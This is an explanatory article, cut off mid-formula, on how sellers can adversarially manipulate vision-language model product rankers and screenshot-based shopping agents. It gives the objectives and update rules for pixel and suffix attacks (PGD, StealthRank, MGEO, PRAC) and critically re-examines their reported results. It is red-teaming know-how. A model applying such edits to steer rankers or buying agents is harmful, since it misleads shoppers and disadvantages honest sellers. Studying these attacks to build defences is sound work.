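# Manipulating the rankings of vision-language models: how the attacks work and how to defend against them

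## How vision-language models rank items, and what a seller can change

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Search engines, online shops and shopping agents increasingly use VLMs to rank items. The model receives a shopper's request and the pictures and descriptions of several competing products, then returns the products in ranked order. Sellers supply the pictures and descriptions, can change what they upload, and earn more when their products rank higher. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) covers all such editing, from an honest rewrite of a vague description to pixel changes that no shopper would notice and that serve only to change the model's ranking.

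Most of these systems work in two stages, since running a VLM over a whole catalogue for every request would take too long. When a shopper asks for "a high-quality mop", for example, a *retriever* picks a short list of candidates using a fast comparison. A *ranker*, here a VLM, then puts the candidates in order. In some services, an agent then buys something based on that ranking.

### From the catalogue to the candidates

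The retriever works with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image or a text so that items with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between the request $q$ and an item $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_d\rVert},$$

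which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. A shop can compute the embeddings of all its mops in advance. When the request arrives, it computes one more and looks up the nearest.

Compressing an item into one list of numbers makes lookup fast but loses detail. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (Maminta and Atienza, 2026) measured this loss by testing 190 open embedding models on matching photographs of groceries to text descriptions of 409 products. The best model ranked the right product in the top five for 94.5% of the photographs and first for 77.0%. In the other 17.5%, the right product ranked second to fifth. In one such case, the model ranked a red can of chicken and dumplings above the product in the photograph, a red can of chicken corn chowder.

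Maminta and Atienza conclude that a retriever needs a ranker behind it, though they did not test one. The 17.5 points are the most a perfect ranker could recover from a shortlist of five, and real rankers recover less. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested rankers on a retriever's top 16 candidates in twelve image-search tasks. The retriever alone put the right item first in 74.85% of cases. Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B, which its developers trained for ranking, raised this to 78.36%, but the 2-billion-parameter version lowered it slightly, to 74.49%.

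A seller can attack the retriever too, but a mop that is already among the candidates has only the ranker left to get past.

### What the ranker reads

The mop request comes from *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which prints the full input given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The input starts with ten numbered product images, followed by ten blocks of text, each with a name, a brand, a price and a description from Amazon. It ends with the request and an instruction to rank the ten products from most to least recommended, based on the images and descriptions.

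The model returned a numbered list with a one-sentence justification for each place. It put the O-Cedar MicroTwist MAX first and repeated the claim in its description that it removes bacteria with water alone. It put the HoMettler Microfiber Mop Pads ninth because the pads "are not a complete mop", although the product's description mentions a mop and bucket set. The word "pads" appears in the short product name, which Du and colleagues had GPT-4o produce from the longer Amazon title. That word may have lowered the item's ranking by several places, even without an attack.

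The model converts everything in this input into *tokens*, each of which is a vector (a long list of numbers). A text token stands for a word or part of a word, and the model looks up its vector in a fixed table. For an image, the model cuts the picture into small squares, and a neural network called a vision encoder turns them into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. The Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested use one visual token for every 32 × 32 pixels, so a photograph of 640 × 640 pixels becomes 20 × 20 = 400 tokens, and ten such photographs become 4,000. A seller who edits text can only swap one entry in the table for another. Visual tokens don't come from a table, so a slight change to a pixel changes their numbers slightly, which makes images convenient for the attacks described below.

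The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer *attention* mixes them. For every token $i$ the layer computes three vectors, called the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$ (this query has nothing to do with the shopper's). Token $i$ takes from token $j$ a share

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})},$$

where $m$ is the length of the vectors, and the layer adds the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ to what token $i$ already holds. The token for "wringer" in one description can in this way take up information from the picture of a mop, and the tokens of the answer can take up information from all ten pictures and all ten descriptions.

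The order of the input matters because a token in these models draws only on the tokens before it. In the input of Du and colleagues, the images precede the request, so the model processes the pictures without using the shopper's request for quality and combines the two only later. Other systems put the request first. Attention also takes the most computation, which grows with the square of the number of tokens. In *Very Efficient Listwise Multimodal Reranking for Long Documents*, Sun, Wei and Hsieh (2026) reduce that computation in their ranker, ZipRerank, by discarding the visual tokens that least resemble the words of the request. They report that on page images ZipRerank runs up to ten times faster than an earlier ranker that writes out its reasoning, with similar accuracy.

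### Why each place depends on the competitors

A simpler kind of ranker judges one item at a time. The rankers in *MIPR* (2026), a benchmark for product search, receive the request with a single product image and title and must answer "yes" or "no". The product's score is the probability of "yes",

$$s=\frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})+\exp(z_{\text{no}})},$$

where each $z$ is the raw number that the model assigns to a possible next word. This is *pointwise* ranking. A mop scores the same whichever other mops are on the list. *Pairwise* ranking, as Cai (2026), in *When Vision Meets Texts in Listwise Reranking*, describes it, puts two items at a time before the model and sorts them by their number of wins.

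In *listwise* ranking, the model reads all candidates in one prompt. It may write out the order, as with the mops, or the system may use a shortcut. Liu and colleagues label the candidates A to P, ask which one matches best, and rank them by the probability of each letter as the next word. Those probabilities sum to one. If three mops have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If an edit by the third seller raises its score from 0 to 3, the probabilities become 24%, 9% and 67%, so the first mop loses most of its probability even though its seller changed nothing.

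Sharing out a fixed total cannot by itself reverse the order of the first two mops, but attention can, because the edited image and text also affect the vectors the model uses to score the other items. Something similar happened when Du and colleagues altered the HoMettler image and description together. That item rose from ninth to fourth, but the unedited O-Cedar H2prO Flat Mop also rose from sixth to first, and the VOUBIEN mop fell from third to sixth. One pair of answers cannot separate the effect of the edit from chance variation in generated text, but an attacker who edits one listing should expect that other items may move too.

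Developers accept this interdependence because comparing items helps a model that has not been trained to rank. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a general VLM, on sets of 16 candidates. It ranked the right item first in 76.76% of cases when asked one question about all 16 (listwise), and in 69.50% when asked a yes/no question about each (pointwise), which is worse than the retriever alone. They suspect that separate answers lack a common scale. Training supplies one, and the specialised 8B ranker that beat both methods is pointwise. Both designs are therefore in use, and results from attacks on listwise rankers may not hold for pointwise ones.

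Another weakness of listwise ranking is its sensitivity to input order, which sellers can't control. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains many images, their order can influence a model's choice more than relevance does. Sometimes the model attends to the right image but names another in its answer. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested older models such as Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o and found that most became more sensitive to order when a prompt mixed images and text, as a product list does. Liu and colleagues present the candidates in the retriever's order, so a mop with an honest listing that the retriever placed eighth may start with an advantage or a handicap unrelated to that listing. To even out this effect, Du and colleagues made each product on a list the target in turn and averaged the changes.

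### A ranker in commercial use

*Pailitao-VL* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes the listwise VLM ranker that Alibaba runs on its shopping platform for requests that combine a picture with text. A retriever first reduces about a billion items to about a hundred. The ranker then compares these in groups of at most ten, because putting all of them in one prompt would be slow and would blur the differences between similar products. It scores each item against the others in its group and against the option that nothing in the group fits. It also rates each item on a fixed four-level scale, from exact match to irrelevant. To merge the groups, the system compares the top remaining item from each, takes the one with the best rating on the fixed scale, and repeats.

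To reach the top of this system's list, a seller's item would have to rate well on the fixed scale as well as beat the nine others in its group. If it leads its group but rates poorly, items from other groups take the top places. The merging rule also holds back every item ranked below it in its own group, so a manipulated listing could in principle push down honest competitors without reaching the top itself. Chen and colleagues do not examine this possibility. They designed for ordinary disturbances such as poor light, clutter and watermarks.

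The system shrinks each image to no more than 80 visual tokens so that the retriever can process a request in 67 milliseconds and the ranker in 76. At 32 × 32 pixels per token, 80 tokens cover an image about 286 pixels square. Fine pixel changes in a large upload would have to survive this shrinking to affect the ranking.

In Alibaba's own live tests, the ranker raised the value of goods sold by 6% in standardised product categories and by 20% in a price-comparison service, and the new retriever raised it by 2% across all traffic. These figures are averages over several days, without error margins, and no outsider has checked them. Even so, they suggest that the order of a few dozen items affects sales enough to justify a company's effort.

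A model's ranking may come to determine what is bought without a person looking at the list. Walmart announced on 21 October 2026 that customers will be able to let AI agents buy for them, either with approval of each purchase or freely up to a limit such as $50 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Amazon blocks outside agents and promotes its own. OpenAI's agents can now choose a product and pay for it once the user approves, though only for a limited group of American subscribers, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents make only 0.4% of the world's online purchases. It also cites a test by Visa in which 22 models failed about 43% of their shopping tasks, and in more than half of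 those failures the agent bought something that did not meet the user's requirements. An agent that buys the first item within its spending limit cannot be relied on to correct a bad ranking, as a person scrolling through the list could.

### What the seller controls

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In Du and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a seller with one product who wants it ranked first. The seller can change the product's image and description, and can add an *adversarial suffix*, a passage at the end of the description meant to raise the product's rank. The image must look unaltered to a person, and the text must be fluent, on topic and within the platform's rules.

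The seller cannot change the prompt, the shopper's request, the competing listings or the position of its item in the input. It also cannot control what the platform does to an upload, such as shrinking the image or shortening the title. Many studies of VLM security assume a much stronger attacker, who can type anything into the prompt.

Du and colleagues' experiment gives the attacker more knowledge than a real seller would have. They compute their edits with the request, the other nine products and the order of all ten known and fixed. A real seller can read its competitors' public listings, but it cannot know which nine the retriever will select for a given shopper, in what order they will enter, or whether the shopper will type "high-quality mop" or "mop for tiles". An edit that works only against one particular list is therefore of little use to a seller.

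Knowledge of the ranker itself comes in three grades:

- With **white-box access** the attacker has the ranker's weights and can compute exactly how each change to the listing affects the output. A shop that ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B unmodified, and let this be known, would give every seller such access, because anyone can download the model.
- With **grey-box access** the attacker has the weights of a related model. Chen and colleagues built Alibaba's ranker by retraining all parameters of Qwen3-VL-2B, which is public. A seller can obtain the parent model but not the retrained one.
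- With **black-box access** the attacker has no weights and sees at most the ranker's outputs, for instance where its mop appears in the search results.

In the last two cases, the attacker can prepare the edit on an open *surrogate model* and hope for *transfer*, meaning that the edit also works on the deployed ranker. Du and colleagues call this the realistic situation, but they prepare and test their edits on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their figures apply to white-box access.

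### How an attack finds its pixel changes

An attacker who has the model's weights first writes the answer they want, such as a list with their own mop in first place. They then measure how far the model is from giving that answer using a *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.7 at 50%. The attacker tries to make it as small as possible.

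For each pixel value, the *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The attacker uses this rate to decide whether to raise or lower the value. Since every operation between the pixels and the answer is ordinary arithmetic with known weights, a computer can calculate the rates for all pixel values in a single backward pass through the model. A 640 × 640 colour photograph has about 1.2 million such values, three per pixel.

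*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) uses the gradient in many small steps. It moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and then brings back any value that has strayed too far from the original:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\!\left(x^{(k)}-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)\right).$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the loss, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the image back within the *perturbation budget* if a step takes it outside. The budget is the largest change that the attack may make to any pixel value. Researchers often set it at 8/255, which is 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the full range.

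Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can move anywhere between 112 and 128. If each step is 2 and the gradient is negative, so that a brighter pixel lowers the loss, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later turns positive because the other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 126. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value.

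The attack works by using the gradient to choose the direction of many small pixel changes, each of which has little effect alone. If each unit of change lowered the loss by only a millionth, moving all 1.2 million values by 8 would lower it by nearly 10, which would multiply the probability of the wanted answer by almost 20,000. This calculation assumes the loss changes linearly. It doesn't, so PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step.

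Du and colleagues use the same steps without a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. Their attack keeps pixel values within the valid range and adds penalties to the loss for large changes and for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, with a heavier penalty on the product than on the background. These penalties discourage changes but don't forbid them, so when a mop is hard to promote, the attack can leave marks that a shopper would see. Some of their altered images do show such marks. Rank gains from this experiment are therefore not directly comparable with gains obtained under a strict 8/255 limit, which restricts visible changes differently.

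## Optimising the image and the description together

Du and colleagues' attack, Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization (MGEO), adds a suffix to a listing's description and changes the pixels of its image, alternating between the two so that each edit suits the other. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the combined edit moved products up a list of ten by an average of 2.25 places, compared with 1.30 for the image alone and 0.73 for the text alone. Du and colleagues claim that the two edits reinforce each other, but their figures give little support for that.

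### Searching for a suffix

Projected gradient descent works by making small changes, so it can't be applied directly to text, which changes only by whole tokens. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provided a workaround for rankers that read only text, and Du and colleagues adopted its method.

For each position in the suffix, the attack keeps a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, so one position might hold 60% "sturdy", 30% "light" and 10% other words. During the search, the ranker receives a blend of the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Because the scores can change gradually, the attack can improve them with gradients. At the end, it builds the suffix from the highest-scoring token at each position.

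Starting from random scores would take longer. Tang and colleagues instead show the language model the product's description, ask it for a text that would get the product ranked first, and start from the scores behind its answer. The attack then lowers a weighted sum of three terms,

$$E=\lambda_1E_{\text{rank}}+\lambda_2E_{\text{flu}}+\lambda_3E_{\text{ngram}},$$

where the weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. The ranking term is the same kind of loss that drives pixel attacks:

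$$E_{\text{rank}}=-\log p(z\mid y).$$

Here $y$ is the suffix and $z$ is the opening the attacker wants the answer to have, "1." followed by the product's name.

The fluency term compares the suffix with what the language model would expect to read at each of its $L$ positions:

$$E_{\text{flu}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}p(v\mid y_{<i})\,\log \tilde p_i(v).$$

The first probability is the one the model gives to token $v$ coming next, given the suffix so far. The second, $\tilde p_i(v)$, is the one the attack currently gives that token. Suppose that after "easy to" the model gives "use" a probability of 90% and "wring" 10%. This position adds 0.33 to the term if the attack gives the two words the same probabilities, and 2.08 if it swaps them.

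The third term concerns words that a simple filter would catch, such as "top choice" or "recommend". It measures how far the suffix overlaps with a list of them:

$$E_{\text{ngram}}=-\,\text{ngram-match}(y,w_{\text{list}}).$$

Tang and colleagues print the term with a minus sign, so using more listed words would lower the sum and the attack would favour those words. The sign is probably a mistake, because in their experiments the term greatly reduced the use of such words.

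To lower the sum, the attack repeats the update

$$\tilde y^{(n+1)}=\tilde y^{(n)}-\eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y^{(n)})+\epsilon^{(n)},$$

where $\tilde y$ stands for all the scores, $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is random noise. This is called *Langevin dynamics*. Without the noise, it would be ordinary gradient descent, which can get stuck on a mediocre suffix that no small change improves. Tang and colleagues reduce the noise over 2,000 steps, so the search roams widely at first and then settles.

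None of the three terms measures whether the suffix is true, so an invented feature works as well as a real one if it reads naturally and raises the rank. In a diagram of MGEO, for example, the suffix adds that a stroller is for babies up to five months old, a claim that does not appear in the original description printed beside it.

### What the text method achieved without images

Tang and colleagues tested their method on four open language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They prepared each suffix with the target product last on the list, then tested it with the target in random positions. On lists of ten, the targets' average rank ranged from 1.46 (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) to 2.50 (Vicuna-7B). With an earlier attack by Kumar and Lakkaraju, which swaps tokens without regard to fluency, the average rank ranged from 3.50 to 5.80.

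Fluency differed even more. Researchers often measure it by *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text was about as hard for a language model to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. On these lists, the StealthRank texts scored between 51 and 110, while the earlier attack's texts scored between about 2,400 and 143,000.

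A third method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses a language model to write texts and develop the more promising ones. Its texts were the most fluent, with perplexities of 14 to 35. It performed as well as StealthRank on DeepSeek-7B, slightly better on Vicuna-7B, and much worse on the other two models. Between 60% and 73% of its texts contained words from a list of promotional words, compared with 10% to 43% for StealthRank.

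Tang and colleagues also varied the weights in a test with coffee machines and Llama-3.1-8B. With the ranking term alone, the target's average rank was 1.6, and 62% of the sampled texts contained listed words. With all three terms, the average rank was 1.2 and the share fell to 6%. A heavier weight on fluency gave an average rank of 1.1 but raised the share to 88%, perhaps because ordinary product descriptions often use words like "recommend". The target ranked near the top in every case, so the attack did not depend on the listed words in this test, and a filter that looked only for them would miss many of the texts.

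### Adding the image

Du and colleagues adapt StealthRank's text search to a VLM by placing the vectors of all ten product images in front of the text and holding them fixed while they search for a suffix. They can compute these vectors once, because the vision encoder doesn't take the descriptions as input. The rest of the text search is the same as in StealthRank.

For the image, they lower another weighted sum:

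$$L_{\text{image}}=L_{\text{target}}+\lambda_sL_{\text{smooth}}+\lambda_mL_{\text{mag}}.$$

The target loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. The other two terms depend on $\delta$, the difference between the altered image and the original at each pixel. The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i,j}\left[(\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j})^2\right],$$

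and the magnitude term adds up the sizes of the changes over all pixels and colour channels $c$:

$$L_{\text{mag}}=\sum_{i,j,c}w_{i,j}\,|\delta_{i,j,c}|.$$

The smoothness term discourages speckle. If an attack brightens a whole photograph by 8 levels, neighbouring pixels change equally and the term stays at zero. If it raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8, like a chessboard, the changes to each neighbouring pair differ by 16, which adds 16² = 256 per colour channel. The magnitude term discourages any change, and it is the same for both patterns because every value moves by 8. A program separates the product from its background, and the weights $w$ are heavier on the product.

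Since the attack has no fixed budget, the magnitude term also determines how far a pixel moves. Leaving smoothness aside, a value that is already brighter than the original will keep rising only while

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial \delta}>\lambda_m w.$$

In words, changing the brightness by one more unit must lower the target loss by more than it adds to the penalty. If it doesn't, the next step moves the value back towards the original. A value that meets this condition at every step can go all the way to 0 or 255.

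This may explain why Du and colleagues could promote some products with small changes to the image and others only with obvious marks. Once the target answer is very likely, further pixel changes barely lower the target loss, so the penalties pull the image back towards the original. When a product is hard to promote, pixel changes can still lower the loss substantially, so they can keep growing.

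### Taking turns

The joint attack runs in rounds. In round $r$, it first improves the suffix $\delta_T$ with the current image held fixed, and then improves the image $I$ with the new suffix held fixed:

$$\delta_T^{(r)}=\arg\min_{\delta_T}L_{\text{text}}\!\left(I^{(r-1)},\delta_T\right),\qquad I^{(r)}=\arg\min_{I}L_{\text{image}}\!\left(I,\delta_T^{(r)}\right).$$

$\arg\min$ means the suffix or image with the lowest loss. In practice, the attack takes a limited number of steps towards it before switching to the other. This is *alternating coordinate descent*, a common way to minimise a function of two variables that are hard to change together.

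Alternating could find combinations that separate searches miss, because the best change to the image may depend on the suffix. If the suffix mentions a mop's second water chamber, pixel changes that make the model detect two chambers might help more than they would without it. Du and colleagues do not show that their edits work this way, but attention lets the model combine information from the image and the text.

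One of their examples fits the idea that edits can make a model give more weight to a feature. After the attack on the HoMettler pads, the model's output still described them as not a complete mop, but now recommended them for separating clean and dirty water. It also listed this feature as a strength of the unedited O-Cedar H2prO mop, which had risen to first. The attack may have increased the weight the model gave to separate water tanks, so an attacker who promotes a feature rather than a brand could also help competitors whose products have it.

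### How far the products moved

Du and colleagues tested ten categories of Amazon products, from baby strollers to yoga mats. Each list had ten products, and each product was the target in turn. When they shortened the product names, they made sure that no two began with the same three words. The opening words of the answer the attacker wants then fit only one product, which gives the attack a clear goal. Product names on a real platform may not be so distinct.

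| Edit | Average rank change | Average final place | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commercial rewriting and image editing | −0.30 | 5.20 | 7% |
| Optimised text only | −0.73 | 4.77 | 16% |
| Optimised image only | −1.30 | 4.20 | 29% |
| Optimised text and image (MGEO) | −2.25 | 3.25 | 50% |

The last two columns follow from the average changes. Since every place from 1 to 10 serves as the starting point once, the average starting place is 5.5. An attack that put every target first would leave the first product where it was, move the second up by one, and so on down to the tenth, which would rise by nine:

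$$\frac{0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8-9}{10}=-4.5.$$

Du and colleagues wrongly describe −4.5 as the expected change under "random promotion", which would mean that their attack did worse than chance. If products landed in random places, their average final place would be 5.5, the same as their average starting place, so the expected change would be zero. A change of −4.5 is the largest possible average gain, and MGEO achieved half of it.

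An attack could achieve half the possible gain by moving half of the products to first place and leaving the rest alone, or by moving most products halfway up. The difference matters to a seller, particularly if an agent buys only the first item. Du and colleagues define the attacker's goal as first place but do not report how often the target got there. Their printed examples include a basketball that went from third to first and the HoMettler pads, which got no higher than fourth.

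The text-only attack was much less effective than that of Tang and colleagues, whose targets usually ranked in the top three. Du and colleagues suggest that a suffix has less effect when the model can also see the products. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different rankers, products and ways of choosing targets. Running the same text attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the pictures would show whether the pictures or these other differences explain the gap. The attack method may also have limited the result. Du and Hu, who both worked on MGEO, had already helped develop a token-by-token attack in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which reports stronger and steadier promotion than earlier methods, but they did not use it here.

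### Whether the two edits reinforce each other

The separate gains of 0.73 and 1.30 places add up to 2.03, while MGEO gained 2.25. Du and colleagues take the extra 0.22 as evidence that the edits reinforce each other rather than contributing independently. They give no error bars, but they report the average for each category, which allows a rough check.

| Category | Text only | Image only | Joint | Joint minus the sum of both | Commercial tools |
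|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baby stroller | −0.4 | −1.3 | −3.9 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Basketball | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Chips | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Desk lamp | −2.2 | −1.3 | −1.4 | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| Juice | −0.4 | −2.1 | −3.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Keyboard | +0.4 | −0.6 | −1.7 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Lipstick | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.2 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Mop | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
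| Non-stick pan | −0.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Yoga mat | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The joint attack beat the sum in four categories, equalled it in two and fell short in four. Its average advantage comes entirely from baby strollers, because the differences in the other nine categories cancel out exactly. For desk lamps, the joint attack did worse than the text alone. If the ten categories are a fair sample of product types, the 95% confidence interval for the average advantage over the sum runs from −0.64 to 1.08 places. The results are therefore compatible with no reinforcement.

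The evidence is much stronger for the simpler claim that editing both the image and the description works better than editing only one. The joint attack beat the image-only attack in all ten categories, by an average of 0.95 places (95% interval 0.37 to 1.53), and beat the text-only attack in nine.

Even if the joint gain in rank clearly differed from the sum of the separate gains, the difference would be hard to interpret, because rank is a crude measure of what happens in the model. Suppose a product needs three more points to overtake the next one, and each edit adds two. Neither edit moves the product alone, but together they do, without any interaction between text and image. The joint gain can also be smaller than the sum. A product in second place can rise by only one place, so if either edit alone is enough to put it first, the separate gains add up to two places but the joint gain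 is one.

A better test would compare the log probability of the wanted answer with no edit, with each edit alone and with both. The attack already computes this quantity as its loss, but Du and colleagues don't report it. They also don't test a suffix and an image that were prepared separately and then combined in one listing. Such a pair could gain as much as MGEO, in which case alternating between optimising the text and the image would add nothing. They don't state how many rounds and steps each attack received either, so it is unclear how much of the joint attack's advantage comes from more computation.

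### How visible the edits are

Du and colleagues varied the weights on the two image penalties to see how much the penalties reduced promotion. The table gives the average change for each pair of weights and the result for one product that started in eighth place.

| Smoothness weight | Magnitude weight | Average rank change | Final place of one product that started eighth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
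| 10 | 10 | −1.53 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | −2.25 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 | −2.31 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.72 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.29 | 1 |

The main results use a weight of 5 for both the smoothness penalty and the magnitude penalty. Doubling both weights made the images cleaner but reduced the gain by about a third. Removing the smoothness penalty made almost no difference to the average rank. Removing the magnitude penalty gave the strongest attack in the table but left conspicuous distortions, so this penalty is mainly what hides the attack.

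Removing both penalties worked slightly less well than removing only the magnitude penalty, although it should have given the strongest attack because nothing then held the pixels back. Du and colleagues suspect that the image became too closely fitted to the wanted opening, "1." and the product name. When the model began its answer with an introduction instead, the attack failed. Both of the mop answers that they print, one from before the attack and one from after it, begin with an introduction. The attack was thus raising the probability of an opening that the model may rarely use, and it changed the ranking further down as a side effect. This mismatch may have weakened the other versions of the attack as well.

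Even with the penalties, some of the image alterations are noticeable. In one case that Du and colleagues count as a failure, a product rose from tenth to first, but its photograph had obvious marks. They do not report how many images had this problem, and they did not ask people to compare the altered images with the originals. The average of −2.25 appears to include such cases, so the average gain would probably be smaller for a seller who has to keep the image looking unaltered, as the threat model requires.

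The suffixes have a similar problem. For the basketball that rose from third to first, the attack produced the words "crafted with for young athletes, this game encourages light 15% lighter than traditional sizes". A shopper would notice the garbled wording but might not suspect an attack, because clumsy writing is common in online listings. The January 2026 abstract by Du and colleagues states that the attack works "without triggering conventional content filters", but no experiment supports this. They do not measure the perplexity of their suffixes or run them through a filter.

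### The comparison with commercial tools

A seller without MGEO could ask a commercial model to improve the listing. To imitate this, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write an addition to the description and GPT-Image-1-mini edit the photograph. Products rose 0.30 places on average, though keyboards and non-stick pans fell slightly. For the basketball, GPT-4o-mini wrote smooth advertising copy that urged the shopper to order now, but the product stayed in third place. The image edits often replaced the background and left no ugly marks.

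Du and colleagues conclude from this that better-looking content is not enough and that an edit must aim directly at the model's ranking. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because MGEO could measure at every step whether its edit was working, while the commercial tools received no such feedback. A seller could supply that feedback by asking a tool for twenty rewrites, trying each on an open ranker and keeping the best. The commercial tools in the comparison were also small versions of models from 2024 and 2025.

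The text-only experiments of Tang and colleagues suggest that such a search can help a great deal. Tree of Attacks with Pruning also uses a language model to write its texts, but it tries many of them, and it matched or slightly beat gradient-based optimisation on two of the four rankers. Feedback from a ranker may therefore matter more than gradients. The MGEO comparison shows only that a single request to a small commercial model moved products very little on this ranker.

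### One ranker, tested on itself

The January abstract refers to state-of-the-art models, but Du and colleagues prepared and tested their edits on only one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They acknowledge that other models may behave differently and that a platform's processing of uploads could require changes to the attack. They did not measure how much of the gain would remain on a different ranker, though *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) prepares edits to images and text without access to the model under attack.

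The software used to prepare an image can differ from the software used to test it, even on the same model. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the standard image processor of Qwen2.5-VL contains operations that stop gradients from reaching the pixels. The study used a custom replacement for the resizing and other preparation steps to find its pixel changes, then tested the finished images with the original processor. Du and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this, or whether they saved each altered image as an ordinary file before testing it. Saving would round every pixel to a whole level, as any upload to a shop would, and could weaken an attack that depends on finer differences.

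Du and colleagues later published a revised version at KnowFM, a workshop on how large models store and use knowledge. ACL's *CFP* (call for papers) lists the workshop as an online event on 3 July 2026, alongside the language-processing conference ACL 2026. In the revised abstract, Du and colleagues present the attack as evidence about "knowledge grounding", meaning how reliably a model bases its ranking on what it knows about the products. The abstract names no additional rankers, datasets or defences, and it no longer mentions content filters. In it, they claim that successful promotion requires "direct alignment with the model's internal knowledge utilization mechanism". The January experiments measured only the products' final positions in the list, so they cannot establish what happened to the model's knowledge.

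The revised abstract also links to a public code repository. In January, Du and colleagues had written that they would not release attack-ready code intended for misuse. Public code could let other researchers do the missing checks, starting by repeating the runs and counting how many altered images a person would notice.

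## Attacks on agents that choose an item from a screenshot

Some shopping agents work from a screenshot of the shop's page and choose a product by clicking on it. They are harder to attack than a model that writes out a ranked list because the seller can't know where on the page the product will appear, which products will surround it, or which answer from the model would select it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) avoids this problem by increasing the model's attention to the product's picture instead of aiming at a particular answer. In a mock shop with five products, agents chose the altered product in 83.7% of trials, compared with 20.7% for the same products with unaltered pictures. The attack needs the weights of the agent's model or of a closely related model, and it had almost no effect on two small commercial models.

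### Why the right answer keeps changing

A computer-use agent works in a loop. A VLM receives the user's request and a screenshot, then writes an action, such as a click or some text to type. A program carries out the action and takes the next screenshot. An agent shopping for a T-shirt spends several rounds opening the shop and searching, then has to pick a shirt from the page.

Du and colleagues could aim their attack at a fixed answer, "1." followed by the product's name, but the coordinates of a click depend on where the product appears on the screen. *MissClick* (2026) describes agents whose model writes these coordinates one digit at a time. The attacker might need (110, 250) if the target is the first T-shirt in a row, and (670, 250) if it is the fourth. Pixel changes that make (110, 250) more probable would promote whichever T-shirt comes first, which may be a competitor's.

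Other agents number the buttons and pictures on the page, and the model chooses one by its number. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, point out that these numbers change when the page loads differently, so "Click 21" can select the target on one load and a competitor on the next.

The competing items change too, and they affect how the model processes the target, as in listwise ranking. The seller also controls very little of the model's input. In Seip and Hein's shop, the seller can change only the target's picture, which covers 6.7% of the page.

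### Raising the target's share of attention

Seip and Hein call their attack PRAC, after the title of their paper. It uses the attention that each token of the model's answer pays to the screenshot. Every layer of the model computes attention several times in parallel, and each of these computations, called a *head*, has its own queries and keys. For an answer token $t$ and head $h$ in layer $l$, the target's share of the visual attention is

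$$r_{t,h,l}=\frac{\sum_{v\in P}a^{h,l}_{t,v}}{\sum_{v\in V}a^{h,l}_{t,v}},$$

where $V$ contains the visual tokens of the whole screenshot and $P$ contains those that cover the target's picture. The attack changes the picture $x$ into $x'$ to make the average logarithm of this share as large as possible:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{d}\!\left[\frac{1}{|T||S|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{(h,l)\in S}\log r_{t,h,l}\right]\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}.$$

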